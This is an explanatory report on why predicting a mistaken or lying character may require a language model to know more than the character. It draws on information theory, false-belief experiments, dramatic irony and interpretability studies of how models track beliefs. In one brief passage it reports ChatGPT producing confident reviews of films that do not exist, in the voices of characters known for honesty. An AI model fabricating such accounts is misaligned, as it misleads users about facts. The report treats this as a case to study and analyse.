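# Why predicting a mistaken character requires knowing more than the character

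## The argument that a predictor must know more than the character

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers build one by running it over a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusting it until its probabilities fit that writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out this way. A good deal of the writing comes from speakers, real or fictional, who are ignorant, mistaken or lying. This report calls any such speaker a character and the system that assigns the probabilities a predictor.

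Some argue that predicting a mistaken character well takes more knowledge than the character has. On this view, someone predicting which wrong direction a lost walker will name should know the right one. The best-known version of the argument is in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk (GPT is the name of OpenAI's family of language models). Within a day, a critic replied that the easiest way to predict a mistake is often to repeat the faulty reasoning behind it, which a predictor can do without noticing the error. Each side is right about some characters, and working out which ones requires a few technical terms and a little arithmetic.

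### Predicting text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual penalty for a poor prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is one bit if the model gave that token probability 1/2, ten bits if it gave 1/1,024, and zero if it gave 1.

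The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time, in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the text just processed. Truth affects training only where it affects which words appear in the text. If a writer mistakenly wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicted "Sydney" has a lower loss than one that predicted "Canberra".

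A predictor can expect a systematic error if it has learned the rule behind the error. With random slips, it can at best learn roughly how often they occur and spread its probability accordingly.

As a model processes or generates text, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for knowledge in them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. They might run a few thousand statements through the model, half of them false, then train the probe on some of the statements and test it on the rest. If a particular weighted sum of the activations separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the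 activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, along with training on human ratings of the model's answers, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. After this, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a human writer would have written next, so an argument about prediction applies directly to the first stage of training but only partly to the finished assistant.

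### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. He supports this with examples of text that is easy to write but hard to predict.

Suppose that a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to find the factors. For 8,633 they are 89 and 97, which takes a minute to work out with a pencil. For a product several hundred digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Similarly, a hash function quickly turns a piece of text into a short scrambled string, but the text can practically never be recovered from the string. A page that prints each hash before its text is therefore easy to write and almost impossible to predict. Yudkowsky's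 point is that the intelligence needed to predict a text isn't limited to the intelligence of whoever produced it. He does not claim that GPT models can do either of these tasks.

Ordinary prose shares this property in a milder form, because it records what happened in the world. People can report the result of an experiment without having foreseen it. A 2026 newsletter essay, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write up cases of a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later spikes a fever, and the doctors can record this without a theory of the disease. A crude model can guess "fever" because coughs and fevers appear together in text, but to guess correctly more and more reliably across patients, a model would need something like the theory that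 the doctors lack.

People make mistakes when they talk, and those mistakes end up in the training text. In Yudkowsky's account, developers train a GPT model to predict these errors, which is different from making them. An onlooker who knows a person well enough can predict which errors that person will make. If the onlooker were an actress playing that person on stage, she would perform the errors she predicted. If her predictions were right, the audience would see a character exactly as error-prone as the original, but they would be wrong to conclude that the actress was that error-prone herself.

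Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who, when asked to make up some words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker could have said anything. A mind that gave "mongo" a 20 per cent chance after hearing the first three words, and perhaps after reading everything the speaker had ever posted on social media, would be doing something much harder than babbling. He concludes that developers train these models on a task harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if the models learned to solve it by thinking as humans do.

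The example of the actress proves less than the example of the primes. The actress has to know her subject's habits, but whether she also has to know the right answer depends on the habit.

### The model, its characters, and three different conclusions

The pseudonymous writer Janus drew a distinction similar to the one between an actress and her role in a September 2022 essay, to which *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* later replied. Janus separates the model from the characters that appear in its output, comparing the model to a law of physics and the characters to things that move under that law. The same model can produce a fool and a genius in one scene. A better model does not make the fool any cleverer, because predicting the fool's next line is as much the model's task as predicting the genius's. We therefore cannot judge how much the model knows by how ignorant a character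 is.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* accepts much of this but objects to the word "simulation". A model that continues a text spreads its probabilities over everyone who might have written the words so far, rather than simulating one particular speaker. For example, given a news item that opens with the American senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, an OpenAI model of the time appeared, on a few quick samples, to assign about a 90 per cent probability to the item coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Even after many more words, the model presumably could not identify which of The Onion's writers wrote the item or in what year, though the writer knew both.

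So the distinction between model and character means the model could know better than the character, but does not show that it does. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is also shorthand. It means that the system contains the fact in a form that can affect its output, which experimenters can check. People who say that a predictor knows more than its character may mean any of three things, and they tend to switch between them.

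The most modest version of the claim is that the predictor knows a regularity in the character's behavior. For example, it expects a man to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia because he always says so. He may never have noticed that he repeats himself, so in a limited sense the predictor knows something he doesn't. But it can make this prediction without ever having come across Canberra, the actual capital.

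A stronger claim is that the predictor knows the truth that the character misses. This follows only if the character's words vary with the truth. Suppose a quiz contestant, when asked for a country's capital, always names the largest city that is not the capital, such as Sydney for Australia, Marseille for France, or Birmingham for Britain. Knowing his habit is not enough to predict his answer for a new country, because the predictor must also know which city is the capital to exclude it.

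The most ambitious conclusion is that the predictor is more capable than the character overall, and would do better at the character's own work or at most things. The examples of primes and hashes suggest that human ability is not the upper limit for prediction, but they don't show how capable a predictor must be to foresee one particular person's mistakes. A secretary can always know where a professor has left his glasses without knowing more physics than he does.

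### What the truth is worth in bits

Whether a given character calls for the truth is something one can calculate, at least in simple cases. Write Y for the words that the character is about to say, C for what the predictor has already worked out, and T for the fact in question. Even the best predictor working from C will usually face some uncertainty about Y. Its average log loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|C): in each situation, multiply the true probability of every possible utterance by minus its logarithm, add up the results, and then average over situations. Any other set of probabilities does worse on average. A predictor that has T as well can bring its loss down to H(Y|C,T). The truth is therefore worth

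H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,T)

bits per utterance. Information theorists call this quantity the conditional mutual information between Y and T, given C. It is never negative. Where it is zero, no amount of training on this character's words will reward a model for finding T. Where it is large, a predictor without T goes on paying the difference however long the training lasts.

Suppose a traveller asks the way, and the right direction is equally likely to be north or south. If the man he asks always says "north", he is wrong half the time, but his answer is certain. The lowest possible loss is 0 bits with or without the truth, so knowing the truth doesn't help. Now suppose the man always names the opposite of the right direction. A predictor that doesn't know the direction can only give "north" and "south" a probability of one half each, for a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that knows the direction can be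 certain of his answer, so knowing the truth reduces the loss by exactly 1 bit.

If a less consistent man names the opposite direction nine times in ten, at random, even a fully informed predictor has a loss of 0.47 bits, so knowing the truth reduces the loss by 0.53 bits. If he tosses a coin, the loss is 1 bit with or without the truth, so the reduction is zero. For an honest guide who always gives the true direction, the reduction is 1 bit, the same as for the contrarian. The measure depends on how closely the character's words track the truth, regardless of whether they agree with it.

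Much depends on C. Suppose the contrarian does not mean to mislead anyone but relies on a compass that points the wrong way. If the predictor can already see the needle, it can work out what he will say from that alone, and knowing the true direction adds nothing. Similarly, an author may know far more than the character but need only the character's belief to write the next line.

The formula shows only whether having the truth would help a predictor. Finding out whether a particular predictor has the truth takes probes and other experiments. A third question is whether anyone can get the predictor to reveal what its character would not state, which we call surfacing. The answers to these three questions can differ. A model that needs a truth and lacks it will predict the character badly. A model may also have a truth that is no use for predicting this character, because it needed the same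 fact for other text.

Prime factors fit the scheme awkwardly. The number 8,633 already determines its factors, so if C contains the number, then strictly speaking T is worth 0 bits. The same is true of sums and, in practice, of hashes, since a good hash function makes it very unlikely that two plausible texts share a hash. Entropy treats every consequence of C as known, even one that would take a thousand years to derive. In these cases a real predictor has the information but lacks the computation, so C has to stand for what the predictor has worked out, not the text it has read. In practice, the test is to measure a given predictor's loss, give it the answer, and measure the loss again. The bat farmer's fever is different because his case notes do not determine it without facts about the disease, which a model would have to gather from other cases.

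### Replies to the argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky within the hour. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that in the limit one should expect it to become much smarter than a human. But he doubted that the difficulty of a perfect score implies anything about a system that is nowhere near one. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without breaking the encryption, by choosing at random.

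Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made much the same complaint with a human example. Some people are driven by their make-up to predict lottery numbers, but we learn very little about them from the fact that the task is impossible. He added that brains also work to reduce prediction errors, in their case about upcoming sensory input. Scott Alexander develops that comparison in a 2026 essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, and calls the two kinds of learning close but not exact analogues. If so, the difficulty of predicting perfectly does not distinguish models from people. Kulveit would look instead at what each system has to work with and how it uses its limited resources.

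Christiano and Kulveit are right on the narrow point that one can infer little about what a trained system does from the minimum of its loss. Knowing a truth may in principle lower the loss by a full bit, but a model may lack the computation to work it out, or the truth may matter so rarely that training never instils it. One of the later commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a decent reply, which is that the argument only requires that more ability would still lower the loss of a model of about human ability. It plainly would for primes, case notes and news reports, so training still favours improvement at the human level. This defends the claim that human text sets no ceiling on a model's ability, but it doesn't show that any particular model has learned any particular truth. Another reviewer on the same page thought the post moved too freely between two claims, that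 being human is not enough to solve GPT's task (true) and that the task is harder than the task of being human (doubtful). The reviewer also remarked that by 2024 a model trained only on human text had become an academic case.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, in order to predict what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. The loss can't settle this question. One can ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, and then ask it to continue the thoughts of a person reasoning step by step about the same story. To the extent that the imagined person does better, some of the model's ability lies in reasoning steps it has copied from people. Christiano thought that each method had its strengths, since models also pick up a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. This is a reason to doubt that the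 predictor always knows the truth before the character does, because sometimes it reaches the truth only by generating the character's reasoning.

Kulveit's most important remark for mistaken characters is about errors. He says that random errors are about as predictable as the lottery, but that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. A model can learn to subtract by a pupil's wrong rule without having the right rule, much as a child picks up a family mispronunciation without knowing it is wrong. In that case the modest conclusion holds but the stronger one fails. A language model, however, reads millions of writers, many of whom subtract correctly, and to predict them all it seems to need the right rule, the wrong rule and some sense of who uses which. But it then learns the right rule because it has to predict the writers who subtract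 correctly, not because it has to predict the mistaken pupil.

A predictor may know less than its character. ChatGPT has produced confident reviews of films that do not exist, in the voices of fictional characters famous for their honesty. A truthful reviewer would know that he had never seen the film, and would say so. The result can be explained by what people post online. People who have not seen a film rarely post to say so, and hardly anyone asks about films that were never made, so a fluent opinion is a reasonable guess at how such a text continues. The character could still count as honest if the review comes from an imagined world where the film exists and he has watched it, but this kind of explanation works for almost any output, which is a reason not to rely on it. The review alone does not show whether the model failed to detect that the film was invented or detected it and continued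 as if it were real.

### Generating a sequence and predicting it

Mathematicians have studied the difference between producing a sequence and predicting it in settings far simpler than language. They usually study a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random among a set of states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example. A machine with three hidden states emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who arrives mid-cycle doesn't know which state the machine is in and must keep a probability for each state, revising it after every symbol. At first each probability is 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (1/3 × 1/2 =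 1/6), so the next symbol will be the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. Following every possible sequence gives seven distinct states of belief, compared with the machine's three states. The excess is temporary here, since the observer always knows the machine's state within three symbols. But a process in the same paper with five hidden states requires 36 states of belief, and Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, study finite machines for which optimal prediction requires tracking uncountably many features. They describe this as the generic case.

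Shai and colleagues then tested whether a trained network holds these beliefs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of such machines, and used linear regression to read the correct belief from the activations. For a three-state process whose beliefs form a fractal, the fractal appeared on a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations, emerging gradually over training. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that each activation was paired with the wrong belief, the pattern collapsed to a point. The process with 36 beliefs is a stronger test, because many of its beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction, and a network that represented only that prediction could have merged them. The trained network kept them separate, and distances between its activations, taken over all layers together, matched distances between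 the correct beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31).

This is good evidence that training a network only to predict the next symbol can teach it about the hidden states that produce the symbols. But the setting is favourable, because every hidden state in these toy processes affects some later symbol. Predicting a character's words doesn't require a network to learn facts about the world that never affect those words.

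Prediction can also take more memory than generation even when the predictor has fewer states. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, compare the two tasks for strings of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Suppose each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.45. An optimal predictor must always store the last symbol, which takes 1 bit. A generator can produce the same string by tossing a fair coin nine times in ten and otherwise repeating the last symbol. This generator has three states (toss, repeat 0, repeat 1) and the predictor has two, but the generator is in the tossing state so often that it stores only about 0.57 bits on average. Ruebeck and colleagues found a two-state generator that needs even less memory. The gap between the tasks is widest when the string is almost a series of fair coin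 tosses.

The same machine also shows that this does little to support the claim that predictors know more. When the generator is in its repeat-0 state, the next symbol is certain to be 0, but an observer who has seen the entire past can put the chance no higher than 55 per cent. The generator's state contains information about the future that the past does not, which Ruebeck and colleagues call oracular information. They define it as the mutual information between the state and the future, given the past. This is the formula for the value of a truth, with the generator's state in place of T and the past in place of C. An optimal predictor's state depends only on the past, so it can't contain any oracular information. Prediction here takes more memory than generation, yet the predictor still lacks information that the generator has. Similarly, a person who has just decided to say "mongo"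 has information about their next word that their listeners lack.

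## A character who missed what happened

Readers of a story often know something that one of its characters doesn't. Psychologists use a short story of this kind. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants to play with the marble. Most adults expect her to look in the basket because she has a false belief, meaning one that differs from what is true in the story.

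The story belongs to a family of tests that goes back to 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others and so predict what they will do. When a person is right about the world, an observer can often predict what they will do from the facts alone, without considering their beliefs, so a person who is wrong makes a better test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in a comment on Premack and Woodruff's article. Children at a Punch and Judy show shriek with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff, because they saw Judy climb out while his back was turned and know he thinks she is still inside.

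Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment, published in 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard when asked where Maxi would look, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Sally and Anne first appeared in 1985, as dolls in a study of autistic children by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith.

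### Blocking the shortcut

A predictor can correctly complete "Sally looks for the marble in the" with "basket" without tracking what Sally believes. It can name the first container mentioned in the story, or reproduce the word from its training text if the story appeared there many times.

In a second version of the story, Sally stands in the doorway and watches Anne move the marble. Nearly every word is the same, but the right answer is now "box". Always naming the first container fails in this version, and always naming the marble's real location fails in the original. If the two versions are equally common, a predictor that ignores what Sally saw can do no better than to give each container a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 1 bit. To reduce the loss to zero, it must track both where the marble goes and who sees it move.

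Even so, the pair of stories doesn't strictly require the predictor to track where the marble really is. To predict where Sally will search, it could keep a record of only what she has witnessed. When Anne moves the marble in secret, this predictor has to register that Sally is away, but it can then ignore the move. The marble's real position matters for predicting the rest of the text, since the next sentence may describe the empty basket or Anne trying not to laugh. Predicting the whole story therefore requires both the marble's position and Sally's belief about it.

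### Oedipus and his author

Playwrights used this device, which critics call dramatic irony, long before psychologists did. The audience knows something a character doesn't and interprets the character's words with that knowledge.

In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a plague is killing the people of Thebes, and the oracle at Delphi has told them to rid the city of the man who killed Laius, their previous king. Oedipus, the present king, killed him in a fight on the road years earlier, without knowing that Laius was the king or his own father. The Athenian audience knew this from the legend. Early in the play, Oedipus forbids anyone in Thebes to shelter the killer or speak to him, and curses the man to a miserable life. He says the curse should fall on him too if the killer is living in his house with his knowledge, and promises to fight for Laius as if for his own father.

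Someone who knew only what Oedipus believes could predict much of this speech. A king whose city is dying would threaten the killer and might well curse him. The comparison with a father is harder to predict, since an ignorant king could just as well have promised to fight for Laius as for a brother or a friend. Sophocles chose a father because Laius really is Oedipus's father. Suppose that eight comparisons would suit the speech and that, as far as the predictor knows, each is equally likely to be the true relationship. If the playwright always picks the true one, then knowing that Laius was the father saves 3 bits on that phrase. If he picks it half the time and otherwise chooses among the other seven at random, that knowledge saves 0.6 bits.

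Sally's search is different, because once a predictor has worked out her belief, the marble's real position adds nothing. Oedipus's beliefs leave several lines open, and the truth helps to settle which of them he speaks, although he has no access to it. The connection runs through Sophocles. (A model that has met the play often in training can simply recite the line, so an experimenter who wanted to test for this would have to write a new story.)

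To predict Oedipus in a play that uses dramatic irony, a predictor has to know more than he does. But on this point it only has to know as much as the play's human author, Sophocles, so it doesn't need to know more than every human.

The predictor usually knows less than the author. A detective novelist may have chosen the murderer before writing the first page, while a predictor halfway through the book has only the clues. Yudkowsky's point about primes partly applies here, since working out the murderer from the clues is often harder than planting clues that lead to a murderer you have already chosen. Still, good readers of detective stories sometimes identify the murderer before the reveal, so this doesn't require superhuman ability either.

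A real person who makes a mistake may have no such author. If a woman writes to a friend that her keys are in her coat when they are in the car, nobody chose her words with the car in mind. Her sentence depends on what she believes, so knowing where the keys are helps predict it only if their location affected that belief. An intermediate case is a journalist who quotes a minister's confident forecast after it has failed, since the journalist knows it failed and may have chosen it for that reason. But with an ordinary mistaken letter or forum post, a predictor can't get the truth by working out what the author knew, because the author is wrong.

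### Character or wording?

Experimenters have tested language models on false-belief stories for years, and critics have objected for nearly as long that the models respond to surface cues. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) covers the early exchange. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman replied with small changes that remove the false belief. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed many of the original stories but often failed to recognise that the person in the altered versions could see the truth.

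Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested language models on stories that block the simplest cues. The stories, from a 2023 study by Trott and others, cover twelve scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each scenario has sixteen versions. The first character either sees the move or doesn't, and the last sentence mentions either a belief ("John thinks the book is in the") or only an action ("John looks for the book in the"). Which place is mentioned first, and which last, varies independently of the right answer. They tested prediction directly by comparing the probabilities that 41 models with publicly available weights assigned to the two places as the next word.

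In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. The best models chose the right place 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for human readers. The average model scored 56.4 per cent, not far above guessing. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). So training on text can teach a model to take account of what a character saw, but most of these models learned it weakly or not at all.

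Kouwenhoven and his co-authors ran the same 192 stories on 17 models and found a cue the design had not blocked. The table gives the accuracy of three sizes of OLMo 2. This model's training text is public, so the researchers could check that the stories weren't in it.

| OLMo 2 parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
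|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "thinks", the largest model is almost perfect when the character missed the move, but right only about a third of the time when the character watched it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how people use the word. We tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when we doubt it or know it to be false, and "Alex knows" when we agree. A model that has learned this will predict a false belief after "thinks", whatever the character saw. To test this, they averaged the difference between OLMo 2 7B's activations for the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions. Adding that difference to the activations for a "goes to get" story made the model more likely to predict a false belief, and subtracting it made the model less likely to.

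This is a real pattern in how people write, so a predictor is right to use it. In Trott's data, human readers lean the same way after "thinks", about as strongly as models in the middle of the range. But because of this pattern, a high score on false-belief stories alone is weak evidence that a model tracks what the character saw. The 7-billion-parameter model makes the opposite mistake with "goes to get". It nearly always predicts that the character will go to the object's real position, because it ignores that the character doesn't know the object is there.

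Stronger models do much better on short stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. The stories vary who paints last, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the latest colour. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both since superseded, made no errors. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test for the "curse of knowledge", in which adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias, putting about 100 per cent on the container the character believed in and 0 per cent on the true one. However, the test varies what the reader knows, not whether the character saw the move, so a model could score just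 as well by always answering that she will look where she left the object.

Models still differ on harder tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) covers tasks in which a model must act so that someone else ends up with a particular belief. On the false-belief items, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.43 higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and human participants scored 0.18 higher than Claude. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) gives results from September 2026 on questions about what one character believes about another's beliefs. When asked to reason step by step, with their extended-thinking modes off, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4 per cent of 1,800 questions correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 59.1 per cent. HopTrace, a more structured procedure, raised both to just over 70 per cent. The old criticism no longer explains the results on simple stories very well, but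 success on those stories doesn't carry over to everything a novelist might ask of a reader.

### Inside the models

Scores can't show how a model arrives at an answer, so several groups have looked at the activations. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to state what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person didn't see it filled. It was right about 95 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent when the story also specified who could see whom.

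According to Prakash and his co-authors, the model gives each person, container and drink in the story a tag for its order of appearance, first or second. Alongside "beer" it stores copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their tags to find the matching drink, first retrieving the drink's own tag and then the word itself. They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

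They tested this by copying activations from one story into another. In the first story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The second story introduced the people and containers in the opposite order, with new drinks, and its right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the second story's question and put them in the same place in the first. When they copied from layers (the model's successive stages of computation) after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story and the wrong answer for both. This makes sense if the activations in those layers contained only a tag meaning "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was working on.

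If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model has to attribute Carla's knowledge of the cup to Bob. Prakash and colleagues found that it does this with another lookback, tagging the sentence about who can see whom and referring back to it when it reaches the question. The evidence for a systematic method is strong, but these stories test ignorance more than error. Nobody moves or changes anything behind a character's back, and the instructions state that people form beliefs only about what they do or observe.

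The painted-cup experiments fill part of this gap, because the observer in them can be wrong. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 changed its answer to match in 99 per cent of 200 cases. They then told models that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. The models usually completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

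Steele and his co-authors found that the model handles the believed colour and the real colour in the same small part of the activations, and that a separate component, at the end of the question, determines which one the model reports. They took this component from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the true colour. The model switched every time to the colour Anna believed in, not the colour from the other text. Removing the component for beliefs from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero.

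In these stories, the truth is available to the model while it predicts the mistaken character, and the words "In fact" are enough to make the model state it. The experiments used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and a few fixed sentence patterns, and the text states the truth outright. The case would be much harder if the model had to work out the truth for itself.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for the two kinds of information in Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained two sets of probes on the model's attention heads, which carry information from one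 token to another. They trained one set to detect whether the statement was true in the story, and the other to detect whether Noor believed it.

Many heads revealed the truth. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but probes could read it from a group in the middle layers with more than 80 per cent accuracy. This would not have been possible if those heads contained only the truth, because Noor's belief agrees with the truth when she sees the swap and contradicts it when she doesn't.

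Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction for "Noor believes this and it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on false-belief questions but fell from 95 to 85 per cent when the character had seen the change. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 per cent. Pushing in random directions made almost no difference. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push raised false-belief accuracy from 47 to 74 per cent but mostly replaced one kind of error with another, so the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent.

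### From what Mary knows to what she does

A predictor of text often has to predict what a character will do, but seldom has to state what the character believes. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the two abilities using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. They asked whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, after revealing that she paid, whether paying was reasonable.

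GPT-5 answered the first question, about awareness, correctly for 98.5 per cent of the stories. It predicted the right action for only 64.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and judged the action correctly for 40 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview was the best of the 21 models at predicting actions, at 84.1 per cent. The high awareness scores call for some caution because the main character is unaware in every story, so "no" is always correct. But a model that had correctly inferred Mary's ignorance should not predict that she will report the mold.

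In another story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour who doesn't know about the snake sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and her co-authors asked it to reason step by step, its reasoning began with the snake and reached the same wrong answer. Writers who mention a snake in a toolbox usually mean to use it in the plot, so a model trained on stories may have learned to predict that the neighbour will find out. This is only a guess, and it fits the moldy chips less well.

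The models did better when the researchers reminded them of their own answers about the character's awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67 to 97 per cent on actions and from 25 to 84 per cent on judgments. GPT-4o rose from 50 to 83 per cent on actions, but reached only 42 per cent on judgments. Gu and colleagues did not change the story, so the models already had the information they needed to predict the action. Without the reminder, they often predicted what someone who knew about the mold would do.

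## A liar who has to avoid the truth

Mary doesn't know the chips are moldy, so she pays for them just as she would for a good can. A liar knows the truth, or thinks he does, and has to say something else. So his words usually change when the truth changes, while an honest but mistaken person's words may not.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. A man who knows where it is always names one of the two empty boxes, chosen at random. A predictor that also knows where the prize is gives each empty box a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 1 bit per lie. A predictor that doesn't know can do no better than give each box a probability of 1/3, because over many rounds the man names all three equally often. Its loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so knowing where the prize is reduces the loss by about 0.585 bits per lie.

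If the man were honest, knowing the truth would save the predictor the full 1.585 bits, because it would settle his answer. With a liar, it only rules out one answer, which helps less as the number of possible lies grows. For n boxes it saves log₂(n/(n−1)) bits, which is 0.15 bits for ten boxes and 0.014 for a hundred. A man who lies about where he was last night can choose from thousands of false answers, so unless he bases his lie on the truth, knowing the true answer hardly helps a predictor.

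If a liar always tells the same lie, as when a boy blames the dog every time his homework is missing, knowing the truth doesn't help predict what he will say, just as it didn't with the man who always says "north".

A liar avoids saying what he believes to be true, which is the truth only when he is right about the facts. Suppose Sally's marble has been moved from the basket to the box, but she thinks it is still in the basket. If she tries to keep it from another child by saying it is in the box, she means to lie but says something true.

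### Lying to someone in particular

*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) defines lying as knowingly sending a false message to deceive a receiver. A liar wants the receiver to believe him, so he has to consider what the receiver already knows.

In the example of the boxes, suppose the listener has looked into the first box and found it empty. Naming that box would no longer mislead the listener, so the liar has to name whichever of the other two is empty. A predictor that knows what the listener saw, but not where the prize is, has a loss of 1 bit. One that also knows where the prize is can be certain of the answer, so knowing the truth now reduces the loss by 1 bit, up from 0.585 bits before the listener looked. But if the man has already said "the second box" and someone asks him again, he will presumably repeat it, and knowing the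 truth then doesn't help predict his second answer.

Oey and her co-authors studied plausibility with a game. Each of 212 students played 100 rounds against a computer they believed was another person, taking turns as sender and receiver. The sender drew ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and told the receiver how many were red. Both players could see the mix in the box, but only the sender saw the draw. Some senders earned a point for every red marble they reported and others for every blue one, unless the receiver caught them in a lie. If the receiver rejected a lie, the receiver won five points and the sender lost five. A receiver who rejected a true report lost five points.

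The students lied more often when the truth was worse for them. Each extra red marble in the draw cut the odds of a lie by about a quarter for students paid for red marbles, and raised them by about 16 per cent for those paid for blue. So knowing the draw helps a predictor foresee whether a student will lie at all, which was never in doubt with the man and his boxes.

The students also adjusted the size of their lies. A sender who is paid for red would gain most by claiming ten red marbles, but if only a fifth of the marbles in the box are red, the receiver is unlikely to believe it. In a second experiment, Oey and colleagues found that senders fitted their lies to what the receiver believed about the mix of marbles, even when they knew the receiver was wrong. Real liars often can't be sure what the other person knows. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose in *Reasoning about knowledge in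 lie production* that liars then consider what private information the listener might have.

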